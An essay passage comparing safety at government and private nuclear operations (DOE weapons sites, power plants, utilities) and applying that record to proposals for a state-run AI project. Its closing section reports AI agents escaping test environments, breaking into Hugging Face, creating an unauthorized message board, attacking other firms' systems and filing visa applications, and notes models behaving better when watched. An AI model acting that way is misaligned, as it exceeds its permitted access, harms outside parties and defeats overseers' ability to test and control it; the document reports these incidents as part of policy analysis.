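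In the summer of 2026 the board also stopped posting its routine reports, including the weekly ones from its resident inspectors. It said this was because it was working with the department on the "document sensitivity review process," according to Exchange Monitor's *DNFSB suspends publication of many regular reports on DOE ops*. The board can still publish, and later that year it released a report on a fire at Savannah River. But the weekly reports were the weapons complex's closest equivalent to a public version of Naval Reactors' incident reports. They recorded small faults promptly, at sites where the operator would otherwise decide what to disclose.

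### Fires in the gloveboxes

The last reports posted for Los Alamos show the kind of detail outsiders have lost. On June 15, 2026, workers in PF-4, the plutonium building that shut down in 2013, were heating a resin in a furnace inside a glovebox. They had a permit to leave the furnace unattended, and came back to smoke and flames. They turned off the furnace and raised the alarm, and the fire burned itself out. According to DNFSB's *Los Alamos National Laboratory Resident Inspectors Activity Report* (2026), nobody was hurt and no contamination spread. The resin held no nuclear material, and the furnace settings should have kept it well below its ignition temperature.

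A week after a glovebox fire at Los Alamos National Laboratory's plutonium facility, inspectors counted it as the fourth preventable glovebox fire in the building since 2023. Nuclear News' *Fire in glovebox at LANL plutonium facility sparks safety discussion* (2026) describes the earlier three, all small: a sanding disk that caught fire in January 2023, a flash and fire while workers were crushing old material that November, and sparks and a fire on a saw blade in March 2025.

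The inspectors were more worried by the fires' common cause than by the damage. Most of the building's gloveboxes have no automatic fire suppression, although the department's standards call for it. Around 2017 managers decided that a detailed fire hazard evaluation of each operation could take its place. DNFSB found that in three of the four fires, someone had changed the work without a new evaluation, so the substitute was missing. Both of the large fires at Rocky Flats were in gloveboxes.

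The department's own staff also checked its contractors. In March 2026 NNSA's field office at Los Alamos refused to concur with one of the contractor's fire evaluations, partly because the evaluation had missed hazards. Self-regulation can also produce penalties. In August NNSA cited its contractor at Savannah River after a worker lost a thumb, according to the Department of Energy's *Preliminary Notice of Violation, Savannah River Nuclear Solutions, LLC* (2026). But the department can cite only its contractors, and no outside nuclear regulator can cite the department.

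A more serious fire broke out at Savannah River's laboratory on October 28, 2026. Workers were recovering a rare form of plutonium inside a shielded box, using far larger quantities than they had tried before, when residue caught fire. The halon extinguisher failed to put it out and leaked gas into the room, injuring one worker. The fire burned for 45 minutes, and some emergency crews couldn't get through security because they had the wrong badges. La Nación's *Fire suppression system failed at a South Carolina lab* reports that tests found no contamination and that NNSA said the public was never at risk. NNSA is reviewing its emergency plans.

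None of this shows that accidents have become more common. Two of the four Los Alamos fires happened before 2025 and two in the year and a half after, which is too few to establish a trend. The Savannah River fire is a single event, and nobody has linked it to the dispute over access. If the weekly reports don't return, outsiders will find it much harder to tell whether the accident rate is changing.

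### Fewer federal overseers

GAO reported in October 2026 that NNSA's federal staff, who oversee its contractors, had fallen from 1,991 in late 2024 to 1,755 in early 2026, according to Defense Daily. Over the same period, NNSA's workload reached its highest level since the Cold War. GAO also found that the cuts had reduced oversight of how sites protect nuclear material, according to *Oversight of nuclear material security cut back due to civil service reductions* (Newhouse, 2026).

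In May, the federal office at Los Alamos had about 75 percent of its planned staff, and DNFSB's inspectors wrote that the staffing plan predated the current pace of work. Managers expected to lose several more people, many of them in safety oversight.

Hanford lost 96 of its 305 federal employees, or 31 percent, in fiscal 2025, mostly through a government-wide offer of paid leave in return for resigning. The headline of Cary's *Safety issues raised after WA nuclear site lost 37% of fed staff* gives a higher figure. Officials told GAO that vacancies had not yet stopped any work. The department has brought in support contractors and plans to hire 22 people at Hanford this fiscal year. Some of the lost staff will take longer to replace, since a federal project director can need up to ten years to qualify for certain projects.

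### The Hanford Advisory Board

The public has advised on Hanford through the Hanford Advisory Board for more than thirty years. Tribes, unions, environmental groups and local governments had seats and chose their own representatives. The board worked by consensus and sent the Department of Energy and its regulators 326 letters of advice.

The department has now replaced this arrangement. The White House picks about 20 members, none of whom represents a group, and the board no longer advises the state and federal regulators. Ray Geimer, the department's manager at Hanford, said the change would empower people who live and work closest to the site. Washington State's Department of Ecology urged the federal department to reconsider, and Hanford Challenge, a watchdog group, called the change a "power grab." Susan Coleman, the outgoing chair, supported it. Cary's *‘Highly disrespectful.’ White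 House to pick who will advise feds on Hanford* reports that she thought consensus had limited the board, because members who opposed grouting tank waste had kept it from giving any advice on the subject. She noted that the department's other cleanup sites already use the new model.

The old board could only advise, so the department gains no new legal power, but it does gain control over who officially speaks for the public. GAO's findings on grout suggest that the old board's caution had a downside.

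### New reactor rules, written in private

The department is also extending its regulatory role to private companies. In May 2025 President Trump ordered a program to test new reactor designs under the department's authority instead of an NRC license, with the goal of having at least three running by July 4, 2026. That fall and winter, officials rewrote the department's safety orders for these reactors and shared the new versions with the companies but not the public.

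NPR's *The Trump administration has secretly rewritten nuclear safety rules* (2026) compared more than a dozen of the new orders with the old ones. The department had cut over 750 pages, leaving about a third. It loosened protections for groundwater, reduced security and record-keeping requirements, and removed at least one key safety post. It also raised the radiation dose that triggers an official accident investigation. Naval Reactors measures its own record against the old threshold of 10 rem. Raising such a threshold can improve a safety record without making anyone safer.

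The department told NPR that cutting unnecessary rules would speed innovation "without jeopardizing safety," and that sharing early copies with companies was part of developing the rules. The orders NPR saw were marked "Approved," and the department published them in February.

There is a good case for different rules. A test reactor that produces 10 megawatts of heat has about 1/300 as much decay heat as a large power plant, so it needs less protection against losing its coolant. Licensing is also expensive. NuScale, which designs small reactors, has said it spent about $500 million preparing its application for NRC approval. Long rules also aren't necessarily good, as the department's own costly cleanup practices show.

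The secrecy is harder to defend. Christopher Hanson, a former NRC chairman whom Trump fired in 2025, said that relaxing standards in private would damage the trust that nuclear power needs. Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists, a frequent critic of the industry, said the administration was taking "a wrecking ball" to the system. Publishing drafts would have taken the department some weeks, but it would have let engineers outside the companies look for mistakes.

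The July deadline tested speed, and a test reactor that meets it provides almost no evidence about safety. If ten such reactors each ran for ten years at an accident rate of one per 1,000 reactor-years, several times the American commercial rate, the chance of no accident would still be about 90 percent.

### The end of ALARA

The law limits a nuclear worker's dose to 5 rem a year. Even below that limit, employers have for decades had to keep doses "as low as reasonably achievable" (ALARA), for instance by adding shielding or rehearsing a job so that it takes less time. The rule depends on the assumption that any dose, however small, adds some risk of cancer.

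Energy Secretary Chris Wright has approved removing ALARA from all the department's directives and regulations, according to the title of a memo. The board's staff had asked for the memo and for drafts of the new radiation protection rule, but had received neither by July.

Critics of ALARA argue that it makes employers spend heavily to prevent harm that may not exist. Nobody can measure the effect of a few millisieverts, and cells repair much of the damage from radiation. In the study of the 1957 Mayak plume, the link to cancer depended on the highest doses. The cost argument is sound even if small doses do cause cancer. The standard estimate is that avoiding one rem of dose prevents about 0.0004 deaths. If preventing a death is worth about $10 million, roughly the figure American agencies use, avoiding a rem is worth about $4,000. A site that spends $100,000 to avoid one rem could save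 more lives by spending the money elsewhere.

Defenders of ALARA answer that the word "reasonably" already rules out such spending, so the remedy would be to apply the rule better. A large 2023 study of French, British and American nuclear workers also supports them. It found that deaths from solid cancers rose with dose, even among workers with low total doses.

Their best argument is that without ALARA, only the legal limit would remain. A worker who received 5 rem every year for thirty years would accumulate 150 rem. By the standard estimate, that would raise the risk of dying of cancer from about 20 percent to about 26 percent, and doubts about the risk of small doses do little to weaken the estimate at a total that high. Few employers would let doses rise so far, but the Navy's workers average less than a hundredth of a rem a year because managers kept reducing doses long after they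 were within the legal limit.

### Pressure on the outside regulator

Giving the weapons sites a regulator like the NRC might not be enough, because the NRC is under similar pressure. More than 400 people have left it since Trump returned to office, and ProPublica's *DOGE goes nuclear* quotes an Energy Department lawyer, Seth Cohen, telling a meeting in 2025 to "assume the NRC is going to do whatever we tell the NRC to do." In July 2026 the NRC proposed replacing its own ALARA requirements with fixed dose thresholds.

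The two agencies still make such changes differently. The NRC published its proposal before adopting it. By September, members of the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) had written to the NRC's chairman to ask for the reason behind each change and the objections his staff had filed.

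## Statistical comparisons of public and private operators

Weapons programs have no private counterpart, but governments and companies run many of the same kinds of civilian facilities, often under the same laws and regulator. If public ownership by itself made operators more or less careful, researchers should be able to see the difference at these facilities.

### Power plants, hospitals and waterworks

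*When Governments Regulate Governments* (Konisky and Teodoro 2016) compares how well public and private owners in the United States obeyed two environmental laws. The Clean Air Act data cover 3,102 power plants and 1,009 hospitals from 2000 to 2011. The Safe Drinking Water Act data cover 2010 to 2013 and include the 4,277 water utilities that served at least 10,000 people. Governments owned about 11 percent of the power plants, 18 percent of the hospitals and 89 percent of the water utilities.

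A raw comparison could be misleading because public facilities may serve poorer places than private ones, and big polluters break more rules than small ones. Konisky and Teodoro therefore adjusted for each facility's size, its earlier violations and punishments, local income, poverty and unemployment, and the state and year. For water utilities, they also adjusted for the age of the system and the source of its water.

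| Outcome | Public facilities compared with similar private ones | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Breaking any clean-air rule in a year | 9% more likely | Yes |
| Serious, often persistent clean-air violation | 20% more likely | Yes |
| Drinking-water health violations | 14% more | Yes |
| Failures to test water or report results | 29% more | Yes |
| Any sanction after a clean-air violation | 1% less likely | No |
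| Fine after a clean-air violation | 20% less likely | Yes |
| Formal action after a water violation | 3 percentage points less likely | No |

Public operators had more violations in every comparison, but the gaps were small in absolute terms. About 11 percent of the power plants and hospitals broke a clean-air rule in a typical year, and public ownership added about one percentage point. Failures to test and report are probably the best guide to how well a water utility is managed, because polluted source water can cause a health violation even at a well-run one.

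Konisky and Teodoro explain the gaps by arguing that public agencies find it harder to comply with the rules and face weaker penalties for breaking them. A company can often pass the cost of new equipment on to its customers, while a public manager has to persuade politicians to raise rates or taxes. A fine on a city falls on the same residents the regulator is trying to protect, and the Environmental Protection Agency "could hardly threaten to put the U.S. Navy out of business." Public agencies also have political allies. After the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a federal power company, lost in court over its plan to build a dam that threatened an endangered fish, Congress gave it an exemption.

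This fits the Energy Department's long resistance to outside regulation of its weapons sites, but the data measure violations and penalties, not motives. Public utilities may also have harder jobs, since a city can't stop supplying water to a neighborhood because serving it loses money.

In 2008 Scott Wallsten and Katrina Kosec concluded from a study of drinking-water violations that ownership made little difference, other things being equal. Konisky and Teodoro reply that the earlier analysis did show several differences between public and private systems, and that it broadly agrees with theirs after allowing for the different methods. When they include every large source of air pollution in their own analysis, instead of only power plants and hospitals, public facilities still do worse, but the gap is no longer statistically significant.

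Most of the public owners were cities and counties, and only 64 of the power plants and hospitals were federal, so the study provides little evidence about an agency with the money and secrecy of a weapons program. Konisky himself cautioned against simplistic conclusions in Indiana University's *Government agencies less likely than private to comply with environmental regulations* (2015).

### Reactors that changed hands

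In the late 1990s many American states opened electricity generation to competition. Price-regulated utilities then transferred about half of the country's nuclear reactors to companies that sold power on the open market. Some officials feared that the new owners would cut corners on safety. Hausman (2014), in *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety*, tested this by comparing changes in safety at the transferred reactors with changes at the others over the same years, so that improvements common to both groups wouldn't count as effects of the transfer.

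Her data came from the NRC. In an earlier version of the study, in her dissertation *Essays in Energy and Environmental Economics* (2013), unplanned shutdowns and power changes fell 17 percent after a transfer, relative to the other reactors. Fires fell 46 percent, serious enforcement actions 35 percent and workers' average radiation dose 18 percent. None of these drops was statistically significant at the 5 percent level, partly because the events are rare. A typical reactor, for example, had a fire about once in 14 years.

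The transferred reactors also ran more of the time, which gave them more chances to have an accident. For a given amount of running, unplanned shutdowns and power changes fell 28 percent and enforcement actions fell 42 percent. Both declines were statistically significant.

Hausman's explanation is that a reactor is cheap to run once built, so every day of shutdown costs the owner a lot of profit. A regulated utility could often charge customers for replacement power, but a company selling on the open market could not. The new owners therefore had more reason to prevent breakdowns, many of which are also safety problems.

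The transferred reactors were not a random half, however. From 1996 to 1998 they ran at 70 percent of capacity, compared with 82 percent for the rest, mainly because of long outages at a few plants. Their record of enforcement actions was also getting worse before the transfers, so some of the later improvement may have happened anyway. Lei and Tsai (2019), in *Market deregulation and nuclear safety*, corrected what they considered errors in this research's methods and data, and found a much smaller effect on unplanned shutdowns. When they left out 2008 and 2009, the effect was no longer significant. Neither analysis supports the fear that competition would make these reactors visibly less safe.

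The study is often cited in arguments about public and private ownership, but nearly all the reactors had private owners both before and after the change. It tests only whether exposure to market prices makes a private operator careless.

Hausman also could not measure the risk of a catastrophe, so she assumed that it rises and falls with the smaller events. In a summary for the London School of Economics, she warned that the result depends on a strict regulator that can close an unsafe plant, and that it may not hold for a plant near the end of its life, whose owner has little future profit to protect.

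Profit gives reactor owners the least reason to take precautions that help only their neighbors. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Price-Anderson and Nuclear Safety Good Buys (or Good Byes?)* cites a book by Kenneth Bergeron, who found that owners spent heavily to keep cores from melting but resisted improving the containment buildings that would hold in the radioactivity if one did. A meltdown destroys the owner's reactor, while most of the damage from a leaking containment building falls on other people. American law also limits what owners would pay after an accident. In 2010 each had to buy $375 million of insurance, and the industry would then contribute about $112 million per reactor, or roughly $12 billion in all.

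### Railways, mines and water

Results from other industries are mixed. In the OECD's *Safety and Regulatory Reform of Railways* (2010), Andrew Evans of Imperial College London reviewed railway reforms in several rich countries. He found few good studies and no evidence that privatization or deregulation had made railways less safe. Most of the governments had also spent more on safety regulation over the same period, so the reviews can't show what private ownership would have done without that spending.

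*Rail safety and rail privatisation in Britain* (Evans 2007) found that the privatized railway had fewer accidents of every type than expected. But more people died in collisions and derailments than expected, because a single crash at Ladbroke Grove in London killed 31 people in 1999. Whether privatization appears to have improved safety therefore depends on whether a study counts accidents or deaths in train crashes.

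Large state-owned coal mines in China had better safety records than small private ones. More than 6,000 Chinese coal miners died in 2003, and a speaker at a 2004 hearing of the U.S. Congress said that most fatal accidents happened in small private mines over which the government had virtually no control. But the large state mines also had more machinery and more inspectors, so the comparison can't separate the effect of ownership from the effects of size and regulation.

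Privatizing water services seems to have reduced child deaths in Argentina. Sebastian Galiani, Paul Gertler and Ernesto Schargrodsky found in 2005 that child deaths fell by about 8 percent in places that privatized these services in the 1990s, with the largest drop in the poorest areas. The private operators replaced public companies that had invested too little to reach many poor households. Nancy Rose found in 1990 that less profitable American airlines tended to have more accidents, especially among small carriers. Lack of money can evidently make both public and private operators less safe.

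### Three accidents at private plants

Metropolitan Edison, a private utility, ran Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. On March 28, 1979, the pumps supplying water to the steam generators stopped. A valve opened as designed to relieve pressure in the reactor, then stuck open. A control-room light showed only that the valve had received the signal to close. The reactor was losing water, but the operators thought it had too much and cut back the emergency cooling. About half the core melted, but the containment building held and the release of radioactivity was small.

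Eighteen months before the Three Mile Island accident, the same kind of valve stuck open at Davis-Besse, a private plant in Ohio, and operators there also cut back the cooling. That reactor was at low power and was not damaged. An engineer at Babcock & Wilcox, which had supplied both reactors, urged the company to warn its customers, but no clear warning reached Three Mile Island. The warning got lost inside a private company even though the problem, unlike the cause of the Leningrad accident, was not a state secret.

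The industry reformed itself afterward, partly through its inspection body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) calls this an unusually effective case of self-regulation. The institute relies mostly on peer pressure, but its inspections now also affect the premiums that the industry's mutual insurer charges, and the NRC backs it.

In September 1999, the private company JCO was preparing uranium fuel at Tokaimura, Japan, for an experimental reactor run by a state body. JCO's internal manual told workers to use steel buckets, which the regulator had not approved. To save time, the workers also poured the uranium solution into a wide tank instead of the narrow vessel meant to prevent a chain reaction. They put in about 16 kilograms of uranium, when the limit was 2.4, and the resulting chain reaction killed two of them. American and Soviet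 weapons plants had replaced such tanks decades earlier, after similar deaths. Japanese regulators had licensed the JCO plant on the assumption that a chain reaction there was not credible.

On March 11, 2011, an earthquake cut off outside power to the Tokyo Electric Power Company's Fukushima Daiichi plant. A tsunami about 14 meters high then flooded most of the backup generators. Three cores melted, and more than 150,000 people left their homes. The company had designed the plant for waves of less than six meters. In 2008 its engineers calculated that a wave could reach 15.7 meters, but managers asked for more study instead of building defenses.

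An independent commission set up by the Japanese parliament reported in 2012 that the Fukushima accident was "the result of collusion between the government, the regulators and TEPCO," the plant's private owner. The safety regulator belonged to the ministry that promoted nuclear power, a conflict of interest like the Atomic Energy Commission's. The commission found that the regulator knew a tsunami could cut off the plant's power and didn't make TEPCO act. The accident therefore reflected the state's failure as a regulator as well as the private owner's carelessness.

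The Onagawa plant, owned by another private company, was closer to the earthquake and was hit by a tsunami of similar height. Its builders had put it on higher ground, and it shut down safely.

Japanese law made Tokyo Electric liable without limit for the Fukushima accident, but the company couldn't pay. The government took control of it in 2012, and in 2023 estimated the total cost of the accident at 23.4 trillion yen, about $160 billion. Because a company can't pay more than it owns, even unlimited liability deters it only up to that amount.

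### Two government-owned fleets

Électricité de France (EDF) runs 57 reactors, more than any other company in the West. The French state founded it in 1946, sold a minority of the shares from 2005 and bought them back by 2023. Its pressurized-water reactors have run for more than 2,000 reactor-years without a core melting. Fuel melted in two of its older gas-cooled reactors at Saint-Laurent, in 1969 and 1980, but the damage was mostly confined to the plant.

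Those two accidents were no worse than the one at Fermi 1, so a fair comparison with American commercial reactors should count Fermi 1 as well as Three Mile Island. That makes two accidents in about 2,400 reactor-years for EDF and two in about 5,000 for the American reactors. If both had the same underlying rate, there would be a 39 percent chance that at least two of the four accidents would be French, so the record gives no reason to rank one above the other.

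EDF also put off raising the sea wall at its Blayais plant near Bordeaux, although it knew the wall was too low. In December 1999 a storm flooded part of the plant and knocked out some safety equipment. The reactors survived, and EDF and the regulator then reviewed flood protection at every French plant. In 2022, after finding cracks in some emergency cooling pipes, EDF kept about a dozen reactors shut for inspection and repair, although Europe was short of power. Its nuclear output that year was the lowest in more than three decades.

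The TVA is a more direct comparison, because it runs government-owned reactors under the same regulator as private American companies. In 1975 a worker at its Browns Ferry plant in Alabama used a candle to check for air leaks and started a fire that disabled much of one reactor's emergency cooling. In 1985, under pressure from the NRC over safety, the TVA shut all five of its licensed reactors. None ran again until 1988, and one stayed closed until 2007. This is a poor record for the TVA, but it also shows that a regulator can be tough on another federal agency when it has the legal power to keep a plant closed. The NRC lacks that power over the weapons plants.

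### Too few disasters to compare

Of the three best-known accidents at power reactors, two happened under private owners and one, Chernobyl, under the Soviet state. If public and private operators each ran half of the world's reactors and were equally safe, three accidents would still split two to one, in either direction, 75% of the time.

If one kind of owner had half the true accident rate of the other, researchers would need about fifty accidents to have a good chance of detecting the difference. If the worse group had one accident per 5,000 reactor-years, today's world fleet would take more than seven centuries to have that many.

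Public and private operators also differ in more than ownership. Chernobyl's type of reactor existed only in the Soviet Union, and both Japanese accidents happened under the same weak regulatory system. Ownership isn't random either, because governments sell some plants that perform badly and take over others whose private owners have failed. *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings* (2015), a statistical study of nuclear accidents, left the comparison of state-run and competitive markets to future research.

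Smaller events are common enough to count, but the counts can mislead. Bizet (2017) found that closer monitoring by local groups made managers of French nuclear stations report more safety events but did not change how careful they were. A plant with more reported events may simply have more honest managers, and the same problem could affect any comparison of public and private operators.

Even an accurate count of incidents gives little information about the worst outcomes. According to *Exploring the limits of safety analysis in complex technological systems* (2012), the rate of nuclear incidents fell by about 70 percent after Chernobyl, but the remaining incidents were as likely as before to become severe. If that pattern holds, preventing small incidents prevents disasters in the same proportion, as Hausman's argument requires. But it need not hold for an owner who has neglected a flood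 wall that is needed only in rare floods. *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings* puts the combined cost of Chernobyl and Fukushima at nearly five times that of the other 173 events together.

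## Arguments by analogy: applying the nuclear record to AI

In a state-run AI project, a government would own or direct the development of the most capable AI systems. People who argue about such a project usually compare it to nuclear weapons programs, because comparisons of power plants and waterworks can't show how a government would run something far more dangerous. No government is publicly known to run such an AI project. One could exist in secret, as the Manhattan Project did in 1944, but for now every comparison is between an eighty-year record and a proposal.

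### The case for state control

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the fullest case for a state-run AI project in 2024, in "The Project," a chapter of *Situational Awareness*. He predicted that the US government would take charge of the most advanced AI work by 2027 or 2028, without necessarily nationalizing the companies. The leading companies might merge and work under a government contract, much as Boeing and Lockheed Martin do for the Pentagon, and a few hundred researchers would move to a secure site. He argues that a company can't protect its software from a determined foreign intelligence service, and that a chief executive shouldn't control an AI powerful enough to decide wars. He also thinks that companies racing each other will neglect safety, whereas a single project with a lead could use some of that lead to make the system safe.

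The nuclear record offers some support for the argument about racing. Rickover stayed with reactors he trusted while the Soviet navy built faster submarines, partly because no American competitor would take his customer. But Aschenbrenner draws mainly on the history of the Manhattan Project and government control of warheads. He admits that the Manhattan Project started badly, with Enrico Fermi waiting months for $6,000 in research money, and that he isn't confident a government project would handle the dangers competently. He doesn't discuss the effects of haste at the plants, such as Hanford's wartime iodine releases. He trusts laws, courts, and checks and balances to restrain the state, but no court applied the national hazardous waste law to the weapons plants until 1984.

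In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, also called for "a Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at every mental task (quoted in Rebecca Gibbons's essay for War on the Rocks). The commission wanted long-term federal contracts for AI and data-center companies. The argument for such a program is that a government can concentrate money, electricity and talent faster than any company, as the US government did in 1942.

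The commission's analogy leaves out how hard such a program is to stop. The United States started the Manhattan Project because it feared a German bomb. By the end of 1944 American intelligence officers had found that Germany was nowhere near having one, but the work continued at full speed. Joseph Rotblat was the only scientist who left because of that finding.

Ivo Daalder, a former US ambassador to NATO, sees a double standard in governments barring companies from owning nuclear weapons while letting them build systems that Anthropic's own chief executive compares to weaponizable nuclear material. Daalder suggests that the European Union buy Anthropic, because he thinks it is serious about regulation. The EU would then own a company that it regulates under its AI Act, which is the conflict of interest the Atomic Energy Commission had.

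Daalder relies on the custody of warheads and on treaties. State custody succeeded in keeping nuclear weapons out of private hands, but it didn't stop them from falling out of aircraft or affect how the plants handled their waste. He also concedes that building a nuclear weapon takes fissile material and state-level industry, a barrier that AI lacks.

In *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (2026), the journalist Spencer Ackerman calls AI a weapon of mass destruction in the hands of oligarchs and argues that the government should take over the companies. Some readers thought he was proposing a bailout, so days later, in *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations* (2026), he added that the owners should get nothing. He proposes using the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president direct industry for national defense. Lawyers dispute whether that law allows a takeover without new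 action by Congress.

Ackerman sees this as a question of sovereignty. He objects that Anthropic is helping to write its own limits through a draft bill. By his account, the bill would let regulators block a model only if it risked killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage. His argument is about who should decide, so an accident record can't settle it. But a public owner can also set limits that suit it, as the Energy Department did when it raised the radiation dose that triggers an accident investigation.

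Some on the right are also interested in public ownership. Techdirt's *The Party That Screams About The Evils Of Socialism* (2026) mocks Trump's supporters for handing the federal government stakes in private companies and wanting to nationalize AI. A minority stake would give the government a share of the profits but not control, so it wouldn't make an AI project state-run.

### Copying the methods without the owner

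Other writers want AI companies to run themselves more like the nuclear navy without changing who owns them. The computer scientist Thomas Dietterich argued in *Robust Artificial Intelligence and Robust Human Organizations* (2018) that people and AI systems working together in high-risk settings must function as a high-reliability organization. Dan Hendrycks and colleagues recommended similar practices to AI developers in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023). Yang's essays on Rickover describe the practices in more detail. Most of these practices, such as stationing engineers at suppliers' plants, don't require government ownership.

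The best evidence for this view is the American power industry, which adopted much of Rickover's method after Three Mile Island and has not had a core melt since. But a regulator and an insurer backed the industry's inspection body. Most utilities at the time were also local monopolies, so they had little to lose by admitting mistakes to one another. AI companies have no such regulator and compete for the same customers.

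### The case for caution

Gibbons thinks the nuclear analogy usefully shows how dangerous it is to leave enormous decisions to one person, but that the two cases differ in who can constrain that person. Voters, Congress and military officers who may refuse an unlawful order constrain the president, whereas the head of an AI company answers mainly to investors. This difference could support state control, but she instead asks for oversight and rules that cover everyone involved.

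Her other main comparison is with "surety," the Pentagon's term for keeping weapons safe, secure and under control. She concludes that surety is much easier for nuclear weapons than for advanced AI, because the armed forces guard every warhead while AI companies make money by distributing models as widely as possible. But her comparison understates how hard surety was for warheads, because she describes today's safeguards and omits the sixteen years it took to withdraw a missile that Sandia's engineers had warned about.

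Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute is skeptical for a different reason, arguing that every major communications technology has prompted calls for central management in the name of safety or security. His argument is a fair warning about motives, but it is weaker against people who cite a specific danger.

In *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, Hatz (2025) reviewed 43 studies that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. She defends the analogy even though the technologies differ, arguing that it provides concepts for thinking about strategy, shows which policies are likely to fail, and makes bold ideas easier to discuss. One of the studies, by the philosopher Toby Ord, bears directly on Aschenbrenner's plan. Soviet spies penetrated the Manhattan Project, so Ord doubts that even security as tight as Los Alamos's would keep rivals far behind. A project that counted on a long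 lead and put off its safety work until the last stage might have no lead left when it got there.

Hatz sorts the studies into four groups: the early development of the technology, international strategy, international institutions, and domestic safety regulation. None is about the safety record of the government's own weapons plants. The studies of domestic regulation look mainly at civilian nuclear power, where an independent agency licenses private operators, which is almost the reverse of how the weapons plants worked. Researchers have therefore drawn few lessons from the part of the record that most resembles a state-run AI project.

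### Safeguards for a centralized project

In *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) proposes seven safeguards to make such a project less dangerous, based partly on interviews with experts. She takes no position on whether the US government should run one.

Technical teams would report to the project's leaders at fixed intervals, whenever the computing power behind a model grew by a set amount, and whenever a model showed any of a list of dangerous abilities. Urgent warnings would travel through a channel like CRITIC, which carries intelligence alerts to the president. In its first year, CRITIC cut delivery times from nine and a half hours to less than one hour.

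Any member of the technical staff could halt a training run through a duty officer. The officer would have no contact with the model, in case it had become persuasive enough to manipulate people. Longer pauses would need more senior approval, and the president could also order one.

Before the project trained a large model, used it internally or gave it new permissions, it would have to present a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the next step is safe. A board of technical experts, with legal authority from Congress, would have to approve it by more than a simple majority. An audit team would look for weaknesses in the project's safety practices, and a separate team would estimate the risk of catastrophe. The remaining safeguards are limits on using AI to speed up AI research, a group to plan for crises with rival states, and a program, perhaps at Sandia, to develop ways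 of verifying treaties.

Much of this has nuclear precedent. The duty to halt resembles the power of Naval Reactors' resident staff to stop unsafe work. The proposed board's membership rules are taken from those of the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, an outside body that advises the Energy Department on its weapons sites. The department must respond to that board's recommendations but may reject them, whereas the proposed board's decisions would bind the project.

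The weapons sites kept working after their advisory board lost its quorum in 2025. Hastings-Woodhouse's design would also give the board binding authority over approvals, so the project would have to stop if the board lost its quorum. That is a safer default, but it would give a president in a hurry a strong reason to appoint compliant members.

The safety case is the weakest part. Reactor designers can use the failure rates of pumps and valves to estimate how often a core would melt, and Hastings-Woodhouse cites a standard of less than once in 10,000 years. She concedes that nobody can yet build a full safety case for models much more advanced than today's, and infers that the project would probably have to pause. Her safeguards therefore work only if the project is willing to pause, but the commission defined its proposed program as a race.

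State programs under time pressure have seldom stopped work before an accident. Atomic Energy Commission officials let the SL-1 reactor keep running even though its control rods were sticking, and the commission approved construction of Fermi 1 despite its advisers' doubts. The 2013 shutdown of plutonium work at Los Alamos is a better precedent for stopping early, but it came long after the Cold War arms race ended.

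### Where the comparison holds

In their ability to predict what they build, AI developers are closer to the early bomb designers than to today's naval reactor program. Nobody can calculate from a model's design what it will be able to do, and new abilities sometimes surprise its developers. Physicists can calculate whether a tank of plutonium solution will go critical, and they can prevent it by using a narrow enough pipe. Early bomb designers could predict less. In 1954 a hydrogen bomb test in the Marshall Islands, Castle Bravo, released 15 megatons, about two and a half times the prediction, because its designers had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium in it wouldn't react. The fallout sickened islanders and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat.

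AI models are also harder to test. Plutonium behaves the same whether or not anyone is measuring it, but Hastings-Woodhouse notes evidence that an AI model can tell a test from real use and might behave better while its developers are watching.

AI also changes faster than naval reactors do. Naval Reactors reuses its designs for many years and trains each operator for more than a year. AI companies replace their leading models every few months, so a model would be replaced before operators finished a course that long. A state-run project could choose to go slower, but it would be under pressure not to if a rival were close behind.

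Instruments detect radiation easily, and workers in Sweden found Chernobyl's fallout two days after the explosion. An AI system can do something harmful without setting off any alarm. But computers can easily record nearly everything a program does, so someone who looks for evidence of the harm can often find it.

Theft also differs, because stealing plutonium reduces the stock, while copying a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, leaves the original untouched. Plutonium accounts could still be wrong, as Mayak's hidden reserves show. Hastings-Woodhouse cites a RAND report which found that companies may be unable to keep weights from determined states without government help. This is a strong argument for state involvement, though not necessarily for state ownership.

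Few companies make the specialized chips that train AI models, so governments can control the chips somewhat as they control uranium. But chips give off no radiation, so hidden ones are harder to find. Hatz also reports that nuclear history has no direct parallel to the spread of a model whose weights have been released.

GAO put a focused mission first among the lessons other programs could learn from Naval Reactors, but a state-run AI project would probably have to serve the armed forces, the intelligence agencies and the wider economy. Aschenbrenner expects private companies to develop the civilian uses once the initial danger has passed, as they did with nuclear power. During the transition to civilian nuclear power, however, the Atomic Energy Commission ended up promoting the reactors it was supposed to regulate.

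Secrecy is the closest match between the nuclear programs and a state-run AI project. AI companies already hide their methods from competitors, but a government can also classify information and prosecute people who reveal it. Aschenbrenner wants constant monitoring of researchers and limits on their freedom to leave. Those measures might protect a model's weights, but they would also make it harder for staff to warn anyone outside.

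These differences make the failures in the nuclear record a better guide to a state-run AI project than the successes. The Navy's success depended on known physics, stable designs and wide safety margins, which AI developers don't have. Many of the worst failures came from production deadlines, self-regulation and warnings that didn't reach the right people, and a state-run AI project could have all of those problems whatever the technology.

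### The companies' own record in 2026

Private companies, the alternative to a state-run project, had serious incidents of their own in 2026. In July, AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks without step-by-step instructions, left an isolated environment where OpenAI was testing them, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Gibbons writes that the agents had also set up their own unauthorized message board. Hugging Face publicly reported the break-in before OpenAI had worked out that its agents were responsible.

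According to Daalder, Anthropic then checked its logs and found that its models had escaped a test environment and attacked other companies' systems three times. Anadolu Agency reported that the tests went back to April, so the logs had held evidence that nobody had acted on. In October, a State Department spokesman said that an Anthropic model under test had submitted visa applications (Gold 2026, *Trump AI directive sparks questions*).

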